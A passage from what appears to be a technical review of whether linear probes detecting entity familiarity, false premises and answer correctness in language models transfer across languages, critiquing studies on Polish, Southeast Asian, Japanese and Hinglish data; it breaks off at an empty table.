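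The preprint is inconsistent about this test. Brzezinka reports the rerun in the results and the limitations, but writes in the discussion that "entity-disjoint transfer remains to be tested". That passage presumably predates the rerun. The abstract also gives only the figure of 96% to 101%. For Gemma-4, the range to use is 74% to 93%.

### Polish questions or Polish names?

Gemma-4 did worse than Bielik even without a change of language, and asking the question in English didn't help. Probes trained and tested on English stems scored lower on average than probes trained and tested on Polish stems, by 0.001 to 0.034 depending on the contrast and the size of the model. This is evidence against the explanation that a model trained mostly on other languages has trouble reading a Polish question. Brzezinka concludes that Gemma-4's familiarity with the entities limits the score, rather than the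 language of the question.

The test rules out a large benefit from English stems but not a small one, since in the earlier study Brzezinka advised against interpreting differences below about 0.05 for a single model. An English question with a Polish name in the middle may also be an awkward input for an English-centred model, which could cancel some of the benefit of an English stem.

The differences between types of entity in the earlier study better support Brzezinka's inference. In that study, Brzezinka measured how widely activity spreads over a layer's neurons, a statistic that separates known from invented names without any training. In the Gemma-4 models, its AUROC was 0.92 to 1.00 for cities and writers, but only 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians, whose fame Brzezinka considers more confined to Poland. The questions about writers, athletes and musicians all used the stem "Kim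 jest ...?", so trouble with the Polish question cannot explain why the AUROC was so much higher for writers.

Gemma-4-12B also behaved as if it understood the Polish prompts. It refused to answer in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the invented ones, compared with only 7 of the famous ones. (In the later preprint, Brzezinka could push these refusals up or down by adding a familiarity direction to the model's activations.)

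Brzezinka also points to how little Gemma-4 could say about the famous athletes. Under the strict judge, the smaller model gave fully correct answers about 3 of the 42, and the larger about 7. This is weak evidence that the models were unfamiliar with the athletes, because the smallest Bielik model got none of them fully right, yet its probe separated known from invented athletes almost perfectly.

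Unfamiliar names are therefore a good explanation for Gemma-4's low own-language scores. They do not directly explain its low transfer ratio, because the denominator already includes their effect. They could lower the ratio indirectly, since training may give more weight to features tied to one form of question when the familiarity signal is weak. Gemma-4's probes were also fragile within Polish. When Brzezinka trained them on one type of entity and tested them on another, the average AUROC was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for Bielik.

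Breaking down the rerun by entity type would help identify the cause of the loss. If unfamiliar names were the cause, Gemma-4's probes should transfer well to new cities and writers and poorly to new athletes and musicians. If the loss were about the same for all four types, the change of stem would be the more likely cause.

### Popularity and the amount of Polish in training

If exposure to the names is what matters, models trained on more Polish text should distinguish more finely between well-known and less well-known Polish entities. Brzezinka tested this with a second data set and twelve models. For each of the four types, the data set has 60 invented entities and 300 real ones, sorted into ten bands by the number of views their Polish Wikipedia article received in 12 months. Brzezinka trained probes to tell names in the three most viewed bands from invented names, scored each real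 name with a probe that had not been trained on it, and computed the Spearman correlation between score and page views. This correlation compares only the two rankings, and is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Family | Models | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | about 0 to 0.11 |

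A consortium of Polish academic institutions made the PLLuM family of models by training Llama and Mistral models further on Polish text. Qwen3 is a later generation of the Alibaba models that the two smallest Bielik models are based on.

Model size does not explain the pattern. Qwen3 rose only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 14 billion, while the Bielik model with 1.5 billion reached 0.35. A permutation test on the twelve models gave a p-value of 0.0013 for the gap between the Polish-adapted families and the others. Brzezinka warns against relying on this value because models in one family share much of their training, so the effective sample size is closer to four. With four families, there are six ways to choose which two count as Polish-adapted, so the same kind of test could not give a p-value below 1/6.

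Comparing two PLLuM models with the models they were built from avoids most of this problem, because architecture, tokeniser and size stay the same. After additional Polish training, the correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in PLLuM-8B, and from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in PLLuM-12B. Brzezinka attributes both gains to the Polish text alone, which may be slightly too strong, because the PLLuM models in the study had also learned to follow instructions. Unless the original models had too, part of the difference could come from that training. Models without special Polish training also differ from one another, since Llama-3.1-8B's correlation is well above those of Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

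All the questions in the experiment were in Polish and the models differed in their training, so this finding concerns exposure to Polish text, not the language of the prompt. A high correlation means that the probe's score follows how often people look up an entity on Polish Wikipedia. The same probe might transfer to English perfectly or not at all. A model with a low correlation can still have a familiarity signal. On a separate test set, probes on Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B told real names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86. Their signals for how well known a Polish person is may follow something other than Polish page views, such as coverage in English.

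Training on more Polish text could raise the correlation because the model sees the names more often, or because it gets better at reading Polish questions. The models' answers fit the first explanation. Bielik-11B was correct in 6% of cases for the least viewed entities and 68% for the most viewed, while Qwen3-14B was correct in only 16% even for the most viewed. English stems did not help Gemma-4, which also fits the first explanation.

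A more direct check would repeat the popularity test with English stems. Brzezinka ran the language switch only on the older set of names. The newer set would also test transfer more sensitively for Bielik, because a correlation of 0.57 could rise or fall substantially, while an AUROC of 0.99 can hardly rise.

### A new language is also a new wording

Each language had only one template, so the switch from "Kim jest ...?" to "Who is ...?" changed the wording along with the language. Rewording the question in Polish might have caused just as large a loss in Gemma-4.

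The earlier study showed how sensitive a probe can be to wording. Its questions about people began with "Kim jest" ("Who is") and those about cities with "Czym jest" ("What is"). A probe trained on one group of people and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.998. When the probe was trained on cities, AUROC fell as low as 0.64 on athletes in the 7B Bielik model and 0.65 on musicians in the 11B model. All of these questions were in Polish, but the type of entity changed along with the opening words.

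To separate the two, Brzezinka asked the Bielik models about cities and writers with the same neutral stem, "Co wiesz o ...?" ("What do you know about ...?"). Probes trained on writers then recognised known cities with an AUROC of at least 0.999 at every model size. Probes trained on cities scored 0.98, 0.92, 0.83 and 0.82 on writers, from the smallest model to the largest. The shared stem therefore fixed transfer from writers to cities but only partly fixed transfer from cities to writers. Brzezinka suggests that probes trained on cities generalise poorly because hidden states for places vary less, but did not test this.

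This control used the neutral stem in both training and test, so it shows that Bielik's familiarity signal is also present after a different question. It does not show that a probe trained on "Kim jest ...?" works on "Co wiesz o ...?" with the same kind of names. In the later preprint, Brzezinka nevertheless cites the control as evidence that the signal survives a change of template, which would limit how much the wording could have affected the Polish–English results. The control also left out Gemma-4, the model for which the question matters most. The missing experiment is to train a probe on one Polish stem and test it on another, with new names, alongside the same test in English. If Gemma-4 lost as much between two Polish stems as between Polish and English, the change of wording would be enough to explain its low ratio.

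The English prompts were in English except for the name, which stayed in its Polish form. A question about Warsaw, for example, would still call the city Warszawa. Brzezinka calls these prompts code-mixed and says that multiple paraphrases, translated names where they exist, and more languages are needed before anyone can claim that the signal is independent of language. The results also cover only one pair of languages, both written in the Latin alphabet. In a Japanese question, Lewandowski's name would normally appear in a different script, so the only part of the prompt that stayed the same between Polish and English would change too.

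## Translating the whole question: answerable and unanswerable, true and false

Brzezinka's English prompts still contained a Polish name, but Xiao and colleagues translated whole questions into languages as different as Chinese and Khmer. At the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, their probes kept most of their accuracy when tested in a new language. However, always giving the same answer would probably have scored about 75% on these questions, so the probes may have kept much less of their accuracy above that baseline.

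### Three data sets

| Data set | What the probe predicts | Languages | Test items per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQAParallel | Whether a question rests on a false premise | English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer, Lao | 1,200 |
| SeaRefuse | Whether the entity in a question exists | English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese | About 1,200 |
| TrueFalseMultiLang | Whether a statement is true | English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian, Thai | 6,085 |

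The first data set extends FreshQA, a set of 600 English questions written for *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) to test whether models' knowledge is up to date. A quarter of the questions have a false premise, such as one about which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. For each question, annotators working with Xiao and colleagues wrote a counterpart on the same topic with the opposite kind of premise. "How many children does Leonardo DiCaprio have?" would not count as having a false premise, because the answer can be 0, but "How old is Leonardo DiCaprio's second kid?" would. OpenAI's GPT-4o then translated the questions into seven languages, and linguists checked the translations.

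SeaRefuse has different questions in each language. The answerable ones come from existing data sets. For the unanswerable ones, GPT-4o made up names of people, places, organisations, events and works of art. In 100 test questions per language, a made-up name replaces a real one in a question written by a person. For about 500 others, GPT-4o wrote a short story about a made-up entity and then questions about the story. On Qwen2.5-7B, own-language accuracy ranged from 93.3% in Thai to 97.3% in English. Those scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o wrote most of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones, so a probe could do well by recognising machine-written questions.

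TrueFalseMultiLang is a GPT-4o translation of Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Xiao and colleagues used it to look for a common geometry. They applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions along which labelled groups differ most. A single direction separated true from false statements on all six topics and in all eight languages. Because the analysis used labelled examples from every language, it shows that a shared direction exists, but not that a probe trained on one language would find it.

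### The best layer and the 75% floor

The transfer experiments used the questions about premises. A separate probe was trained for each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers in each of eight languages, and all 224 probes were tested in all eight languages. Even at the 19th layer, where transfer was best, the English-trained probe scored 89% in English and 79% in Khmer. Differences between layers and languages were broadly similar in Llama-3.1-8B and in the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters.

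These scores appear to come from the original 600 questions, without the counterparts, because Xiao and colleagues mention training sets of about 480 questions, which is four fifths of 600. When they added the counterparts, the accuracies they highlight for Qwen2.5-14B were only 0.66 to 0.72. Judging by the percentages reported for the models' own answers, 147 of the original questions have a false premise, so a probe that always predicted a true premise would be right about 75% of the time.

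The English-trained probe scores 14 points above guessing in English but 4 points above guessing in Khmer. It loses more than 70% of its advantage, although part of that loss could come from a shifted cut-off.

Transfer was better on average than in this example. Xiao and colleagues found that probes on a question's last token scored 86.8% in the language they were trained on and 84.0% in others. If the same floor applies, these probes kept about three quarters of their advantage over it. Probes on the average of all tokens scored 86.1% and 79.5%, so they kept only about 40%. Averaging probably brings in hidden states from the middle of the question, which reflect the words of a particular language more than the meaning of the whole question.

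The counterparts also make the test fairer. In the original set, questions with false premises may differ from the rest in topic or style, and a probe could learn that difference instead. Pairing each question with a counterpart on the same topic removes much of the difference and lowers the baseline accuracy to 50%.

### Does Khmer transfer best?

Xiao and colleagues claim that probes trained on low-resource languages, those with little text to train on, transfer best to other languages. As evidence, they cite a probe trained on Khmer that performed consistently in all languages and at all layers. They infer that the features needed to classify Khmer questions also exist in the model's hidden states for English, but that the features that work for English are missing in Khmer.

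The Khmer probe's consistent scores across layers are a reason to suspect that it learned very little. When the signal is weak and three quarters of the training questions have the same label, a linear probe gives nearly every question that label. It then scores about 75% at every layer, even the 3rd, where the other probes transfer badly.

The choice of denominator also makes Khmer's transfer look better. Suppose a Khmer-trained probe scored 80% on both Khmer and English. Dividing its English score by its Khmer score would give a transfer ratio of 100%. Dividing instead by the 89% that an English-trained probe scores on English would give 90%, or only 36% after subtracting the 75% floor from both scores.

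Probes may do poorly when tested on Khmer because Khmer questions are harder for any probe, so the poor results don't establish that English features are missing in Khmer. Without a hint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself challenged 31% of the false premises in English but only 8% in Khmer, so it may often have failed to understand the Khmer questions.

### Mean shifting moves the cut-off

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of aligning the hidden states of two languages without retraining the model. The simpler one, mean shifting, adds the difference between the two languages' averages to every hidden state in the test language:

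$$x' = x + (\mu_s - \mu_t)$$

where $\mu_s$ is the average in the probe's training language and $\mu_t$ the average in the test language. For a linear probe, this has the same effect as moving the cut-off, so it can restore accuracy but cannot change the AUROC for that language.

Averaged over English, Thai and Chinese, it had these effects on cross-language accuracy:

| Layer | No shift | Averages from the same questions | Averages from unrelated questions |
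|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

Even with the 22-point gain at layer 4, the probe only matches a baseline that always predicts a true premise. At layers 17 and 18, where the probes work well, the shift adds about one point or less. These three languages all have plenty of training text, so the effect could be larger for languages with less, such as Khmer or Lao. Computing the averages does not require translated questions, since about 7,000 unrelated questions per language worked nearly as well.

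Xiao and colleagues conclude that the difference between languages lies largely in the average. This fits the early layers, where a shifted cut-off evidently caused most of the loss, but it fits the later layers of the 72B model less well. The accuracies highlighted for that model, after some additional training on translation, are 0.856, 0.874, 0.886 and 0.891, presumably for plain transfer, mean shifting, the second alignment method and own-language probes, in that order. Mean shifting would then close about half of the gap between plain transfer and own-language probes, and the second method about 86%. The loss that remains after a mean shift must involve the ranking of the questions or a cut-off that the averages do not fully correct.

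### Linear projection trains a new probe

The second method, linear projection, can rotate and stretch the hidden states as well. Let $X_s$ and $X_t$ contain the hidden states of the same training questions in the probe's language and in the test language, one question per row. The method looks for the matrix $W$ that best turns one into the other:

$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert X_s - X_t W \rVert_F^2 = X_t^{+} X_s$$

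where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared errors and $X_t^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. A new hidden state $x$ in the test language becomes $xW$, and the old probe scores the result. In Qwen2.5-7B, this nearly closed the gap to own-language accuracy. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the projection captures a real geometric relationship between the languages.

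The algebra suggests a less interesting explanation. If the old probe has weights $w$ and offset $b$, its score for a projected state is

$$xWw + b = x\,\big[X_t^{+}(X_s w)\big] + b$$

The term $X_s w$ lists the old probe's scores, before the offset, on the training questions. The bracket is the least-squares solution for predicting those scores from the test language's hidden states. Projecting the states and applying the old probe is therefore the same as training a new probe in the test language with the old probe's scores as its targets. The old probe was trained on the same questions, so its scores largely reproduce their labels, which also apply to the translations.

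This could work even if the two languages had no geometry in common. If random numbers replaced the English hidden states of the 480 training questions, a linear probe could still fit all 480 labels, because each hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. The projection would then pass those labels on to Khmer. High accuracy after projection therefore shows that a linear probe can find the information in each language, but it is little evidence that one language is a rotated copy of the other.

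A better test would learn $W$ from a large collection of translated sentences unrelated to the labelled questions. Xiao and colleagues also suggest using larger collections, but their reason is that the matrices could then be computed in advance. Limiting $W$ to a pure rotation would also help, because it would make $W$ less able to fit the labels.

The new probe may be worse than one trained directly on the labels, because least squares also fits chance features of the training questions. On the harder set with counterparts, the values highlighted for Qwen2.5-14B are 0.658, 0.682, 0.691 and 0.722. If the lowest is the score for plain transfer and the highest is the own-language score, the better of the two alignment methods closed about half of the gap.

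### When another language's probe does better

In Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for four languages came from a probe trained on a different language and applied after projection:

| Test language | Training language of the best probe | Layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | Chinese | 30 | 88.3% |
| Malay | Chinese | 30 | 88.6% |
| Khmer | Malay | 29 | 88.2% |
| Lao | Thai | 32 | 86.6% |

A small lead could be luck. Each winner is the best of many combinations of training language and layer, and the seven other languages offer seven times as many candidates as the test language's own probes. Even if all 600 questions were used for testing, the 95% interval around 88% would be about ±2.6 points. There may also be a real advantage. After projection, the Chinese probe is in effect a Thai probe trained on graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels, and graded scores could be better targets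 because they also indicate which questions are clear-cut.

A linear read-out of Khmer hidden states reached 88.2%, about as high as in Thai and Malay, so the information is present in Khmer, at least in the 14B model. This is evidence against the claim that the features useful in high-resource languages are missing from low-resource ones. Without projection, an English-trained probe may fail on Khmer because the information lies in a different direction.

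Xiao and colleagues also found that probes trained on Khmer did better on other languages, once those languages' states were projected into the Khmer space, than on Khmer itself. They call this weak-to-strong generalisation and suggest that the projection removes noise from English states. A simpler explanation follows from the algebra. A Khmer probe applied to projected English states is an English probe trained on the Khmer probe's scores, so it should do about as well as other English probes, which beat Khmer ones.

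To support the idea of denoising, Xiao and colleagues measured how widely the hidden states spread in two ways. Effective dimensionality is the number of principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, needed to account for 95% of the variance. The participation ratio weights each direction by its share of the variance and would be 10 if the variance were spread evenly over ten directions.

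| Hidden states | Effective dimensionality | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| English, original | 116 | 26.3 |
| English, projected onto Khmer | 87 | 19.3 |
| Khmer, original | 103 | 15.9 |
| Khmer, projected onto English | 97 | 18.1 |

The authors interpret the fall from 116 to 87 dimensions as the removal of irrelevant detail. But the dimensionality of the Khmer states also falls when they are projected onto English, though by less. Every projected state is a weighted mixture of training states from the other language, so English would be expected to become more compact when mixed from Khmer states, and Khmer's participation ratio to rise when mixed from English ones. Neither measure uses the labels, so they can't separate noise from useful information. The Khmer states may be compact because they contain only relevant information, as the authors suggest, or because they don't distinguish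 between many of the questions. One way to test whether discarding detail helps would be to reduce the English states to 87 principal components without using Khmer, and retrain the English probe.

### Fine-tuning on translation

Xiao and colleagues also trained the models themselves to translate SeaRefuse questions, for example from Khmer to English, without labels showing which were answerable. In Qwen2.5-7B, average own-language accuracy on false premises at the best layer rose by 2.3 points to 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10 points, including in languages outside the pair. Translation training may keep the languages closer together in these layers, where they normally separate again.

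On SeaRefuse, accuracy in Chinese rose from 93.6% to 95.9%, although the training had not involved Chinese. Accuracy in English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese changed by less than half a percentage point. The paper suggests a kind of self-defence, in which unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safety mechanisms tied to the model's strongest language, but it does not isolate this cause. If this explanation were right, training only on translations of answerable questions should not help Chinese.

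### Comparing the probes themselves

Researchers can also train a separate probe in each language and compare the probes' weights, rather than move one probe between languages. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this early on in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, using small Qwen and Gemma models and 16 languages. They used Google Translate to translate 1,496 statements about cities, such as "The city of Lyon is in France", and 1,000 hotel reviews labelled as positive or negative.

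In Qwen-1.8B, the German and French probes for hotel reviews had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the English one in most layers. Similarities typically stayed below 0.3 for languages such as Tamil, Telugu and Oriya. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for the statements about cities.

A low similarity is ambiguous because a badly trained probe points in a nearly random direction. If the errors of two probes are independent, then

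$$\cos(w_A, w_B) \approx r_A\, r_B \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the directions the two probes would find with unlimited data, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the cosines between those ideal directions and the ones the probes actually learned. If both are 0.8, two languages with identical ideal directions would show a similarity of only 0.64, much like German and English. In practice, probes trained on translations of the same statements may share some errors, which pushes the similarity up. Comparing two probes trained on different statements in the same language would show how high the figure can go.

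For the low-resource languages, there was often no working probe to compare. On the statements about cities, Qwen-7B's probes reached 99% in English and 98% in German, but 50% in Hindi and 39% in Tamil. With about 300 test statements, 39% is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be due to chance. One possible cause is that the data contain a true and a false statement about the same city, and the random split put one in training and the other in the test. A probe that had memorised the city's label would then get the second statement wrong. Gemma-7B's probes did better in both languages, with 76% in Hindi and 70% in Tamil, so the languages and their translations alone don't explain the failure.

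Ramos Fernandez's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, avoids some of these problems. It used 9,840 pairs of sentences in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. The probe predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many pairs describe everyday scenes, such as a woman wearing a hat, so shared names are unlikely to explain successful transfer. The probes transferred best between languages in the middle layers, where their weights were also most alike, and Japanese was the outlier throughout.

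The thesis includes Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model whose training data were 1.8% Japanese, 1.7% Spanish and 1.6% Dutch. Japanese differed from the other languages in this model too, so its share of the training text cannot explain the difference. Ramos Fernandez points to Japanese script and grammar. The Japanese data set also has its own labels, which agree with the English ones for only 86.6% of the pairs, so even a perfect probe for the English labels would be less accurate on the Japanese data.

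Word overlap may have helped transfer in all four languages. In English, the two sentences share 36% of their words on average when they are logically unrelated, 61% when one follows from the other, and 66% when they contradict each other. The Japanese figures are 27%, 61% and 55%. A probe that measured overlap would separate unrelated pairs from the rest fairly well in either language without representing the logical relation between the sentences.

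### Changing the task instead of the language

Truth probes seem to work better on translated questions than on a new type of task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct on seven English data sets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between general-knowledge sets but mostly failed elsewhere. Probes trained on six of the sets did not work well on the seventh, and using a more complex probe did not fix this.

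Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The title calls such directions orthogonal, which overstates the result. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular. Probes trained on two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7. When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few of the numbers in each hidden state, those two probes shared more than 30% of the numbers they used, while most other pairs shared less than 15%. Across all pairs, similarity explained about a third of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on a new task.

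Transfer between languages is a less demanding test of a probe than transfer between topics. A translated question keeps its topic, its format and usually its label, so a probe that relies on a feature of one topic can still succeed in another language. A truth direction that works only for trivia could therefore transfer well between languages. A study could separate the effects of language and topic by training a probe on English trivia and testing it on Thai trivia, English arithmetic and Thai arithmetic.

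Some probes may detect recall rather than truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge. If so, a probe could fail on arithmetic because arithmetic depends less on recall than trivia does. Translation would then be a problem mainly for facts that the model can recall in only one of the two languages.

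## Predicting whether the answer will be right in another language

A language model may correctly answer "Canberra" when asked in English for the capital of Australia, but answer "Sydney" when asked in Polish. A probe that predicts whether the model's answer is correct therefore has to give the English question a high score and the Polish one a low score.

Facts often fail to carry over from one language to another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) examined a model that had learned about certain entities from English text and had no exposure to them in Persian. The model scored 39.9% on a measure of how many of those facts it could use in Persian, against an empirical floor of 26.0%, so it could not use most of what it had learned in English.

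### French-trained probes in five other languages

Kyriakou and colleagues tested correctness probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They took up to 5,237 questions per language from MKQA, a collection of short factual questions that people translated from English. Another 4,215 came from Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam benchmark. Its questions are multiple-choice, so they kept only those that make sense without the options. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to check whether each answer matched the reference.

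Their linear probe reads a weighted average of the hidden states in all $L$ layers:

$$\bar h = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{u_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

The layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1. Training sets the numbers $u_\ell$ together with the probe's own weights. In the main experiment, all the training answers were in French. Spanish is close to French, while English is more distant but dominates the models' training text.

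These are the AUROCs for Qwen3 on MKQA at the last token of the answer:

| Test language | Answers judged correct | French-trained probe | Own-language probe | Transfer ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 99% | 97% |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 101% | 103% |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 89% | 72% |
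| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 90% | 71% |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 74% | 38% |

A probe trained on Japanese does better than any other own-language probe in the table, so a missing signal does not explain the Japanese result. The large losses occur with particular combinations of model and training language. On Llama, the French-trained probe scored 0.77 in Japanese, close to the own-language score of 0.80, but an English-trained probe fell to 0.64. On Qwen3, an English-trained probe reached 0.78.

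Some of the Japanese labels are also wrong. Two native speakers per language checked 50 answers, and the figures imply that the judge rejected 5 of the 13 Japanese answers that both speakers accepted. If that rate held throughout, Llama's accuracy on MKQA in Japanese would be about 20% instead of 14%. Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the gap of 0.23 for Qwen3, because the probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87 with labels from the same judge. But that probe may have learned to predict some of the judge's errors, which would inflate its score.

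### How far distance explains the loss

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that AUROC falls roughly with linguistic distance from the training language. The table above fits this poorly, because Russian, with its different alphabet, does better than English or Polish. Averages over both models and both question sets fit better. They show how much AUROC a probe loses at the last answer token, compared with an own-language probe:

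| Test language | French-trained | English-trained |
|---|---|---|
| French | – | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| English | 0.04 | – |
| Polish | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Russian | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Japanese | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The French column depends heavily on Qwen3's result for MKQA. Without it, the average loss in Japanese is about 0.04, less than the 0.06 in Russian. The English column is more orderly, but the languages least like English probably also have less training text, and six languages are too few to separate the two effects. Even with thirteen languages, Rahbar found much stronger evidence for the direction of such a trend than for its size.

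The proposed mechanism is that hidden states differ more between distant languages. This difference lowers AUROC only if it rotates the direction that separates right from wrong answers or adds variation along the probe's direction. An offset alone would not lower it.

The common signal seems to be strongest in the middle layers. At the last answer token, training gave little weight to early layers and more to middle ones, and removing middle layers from the average made the probe worse. Removing late layers sometimes improved it, probably because the probe had picked up features of French there that don't help in other languages. The exact weights matter little. A probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well, probably because later layers still contain information from the middle ones.

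### Why calibration behaves differently

A calibrated probe gives a probability of 70% to answers that turn out to be correct 70% of the time. Kyriakou and colleagues measure calibration by sorting the $N$ predictions into ten bins and comparing the average predicted probability in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{share correct}_k - \text{average prediction}_k\big|$$

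Here $n_k$ is the number of predictions in bin $k$. ECE stands for expected calibration error, and 0 is best.

The right probability $p$ for an answer depends on the hidden state $h$ and on how often the model is right in that language. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{P(h \mid \text{correct})}{P(h \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's accuracy in the language. Llama answers 27% of the MKQA questions correctly in French and 14% in Japanese. Even if the hidden states of right and wrong answers looked exactly the same in both languages, a state that deserves 50% in French would deserve only 31% in Japanese. A French-trained probe doesn't make this adjustment and is overconfident in Japanese. Its AUROC doesn't suffer, because the missing correction is the same for every Japanese answer.

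This is why Kyriakou and colleagues expect ranking to depend on distance and calibration to depend on how similar the model's accuracy is in the two languages. The results for Llama's English-trained probes broadly fit this expectation. On MKQA, the probes' calibration error is 0.20 in Spanish and 0.23 in French, where Llama is right about a quarter of the time, and 0.68 in Japanese, where it is right least often.

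Differences in accuracy do not explain the calibration errors of the French-trained probes on Llama. The model's accuracy is 24% in Spanish and 26% in Polish, both close to the 27% in French, yet the calibration error is 0.54 in Spanish and only 0.15 in Polish. Adjusting for the small difference in accuracy between French and Spanish should lower a prediction of 50% only to 46%. An error of 0.54 means that the probe gave Spanish answers an average probability of being right of nearly 80%, or not much less.

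A likelier cause is an offset between French and Spanish hidden states. Before applying the probe, Kyriakou and colleagues subtract the average French hidden state at each layer, even when the question is in another language. If Spanish states have a different average, the difference shifts all Spanish scores up or down together. The AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for a probe trained on Spanish, is what we would expect if an offset caused most of the problem. Subtracting the Spanish average instead would test this, and would require no labelled Spanish answers.

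The training method also makes the probabilities too high. Correct answers are rare, so Kyriakou and colleagues weight them more heavily in training, in proportion to the ratio of wrong to correct answers. For Qwen3 in French, a probe that fitted this objective perfectly would assign a 50% probability to an answer with an 18% chance of being right. A low calibration error in another language can therefore be partly luck, if an offset happens to cancel this bias.

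They suggest recalibrating the probe, for example by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant. This alone could not repair the Spanish scores, because it leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged and keeps higher predictions above 50%. The correction also needs an offset for each language. Paganelli and colleagues had the same difficulty with mathematics problems, where one formula for all languages removed little of the error.

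### A difficult question or a wrong answer?

A probe could transfer well between languages by detecting which questions are easy, even if it can't detect whether the model will answer a particular question correctly in a particular language. Suppose that 40% of questions are easy, and that in every language a model correctly answers 60% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy would be 27%, the same as Llama's on MKQA in French. A probe that detected only whether a question is easy would have an AUROC of 0.83 in every language, about as high as the best scores in the experiment. It would give the Canberra question the same score in English and Polish.

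Comparing results at the prompt point and the last answer token partly tests whether a probe uses the answer, because only the second position reflects what the model wrote. For Qwen3's French-trained probes on MKQA, AUROC in Spanish rises from 0.71 at the prompt point to 0.82 at the last answer token. The probes evidently use something about the answer, and that part transfers to Spanish.

In English, the French-trained probe scores 0.70 at both positions, while an English-trained probe improves from 0.70 to 0.78, so information about the answer is present in English too, but the French-trained probe gains nothing from it. In Japanese, the French-trained probe scores only 0.57 at the prompt point, against 0.78 for a Japanese-trained one, so even the signal before the answer hardly transfers.

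The most direct test would take questions that the model gets right in only one of two languages and check whether the probe scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. For Llama in English and Japanese, MKQA must contain at least 1,200 such questions. The test would need cases in both directions, since otherwise a probe that scored all English answers higher could do well. Kyriakou and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They keep the share of correct answers equal in training and test data, but this does not prevent the same question from appearing in both in different languages, so a probe might also benefit from having been trained on the French version of an easy question.

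Sequence likelihood, the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer, is a simpler measure than the probe and needs no training. For Qwen3 on MKQA, its AUROC is between 0.79 and 0.82 in all six languages, well above that of the French-trained probe in English, Polish and Japanese. The probe may therefore be measuring much the same confidence that the model's output already shows. The probe's clearest advantage is in calibration, where its errors are 0.12 to 0.24 across the six languages and those of sequence likelihood are above 0.5.

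### Answers to mixed Hindi and English

Many people in South Asia type Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Tanveer Singh asks whether a probe trained on only Hindi or only English still works on Hinglish. Singh gave 2,242 Hindi, 1,190 English and 2,242 Hinglish items to Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and collected 17,022 answers.

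Each item has a passage and a question, and the models were told to answer only from the passage. The label is whether the answer agrees with a reference taken from that passage. A model can succeed without having stored the fact, or fail despite remembering it correctly if the passage differs. The probe is therefore better evidence about whether a model's answers are faithful to a text than about what the model knows.

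These are the AUROCs of the linear probes:

| Model and token | Hindi-trained, on Hinglish | English-trained, on Hinglish | Hinglish-trained, on Hinglish | English-trained, on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
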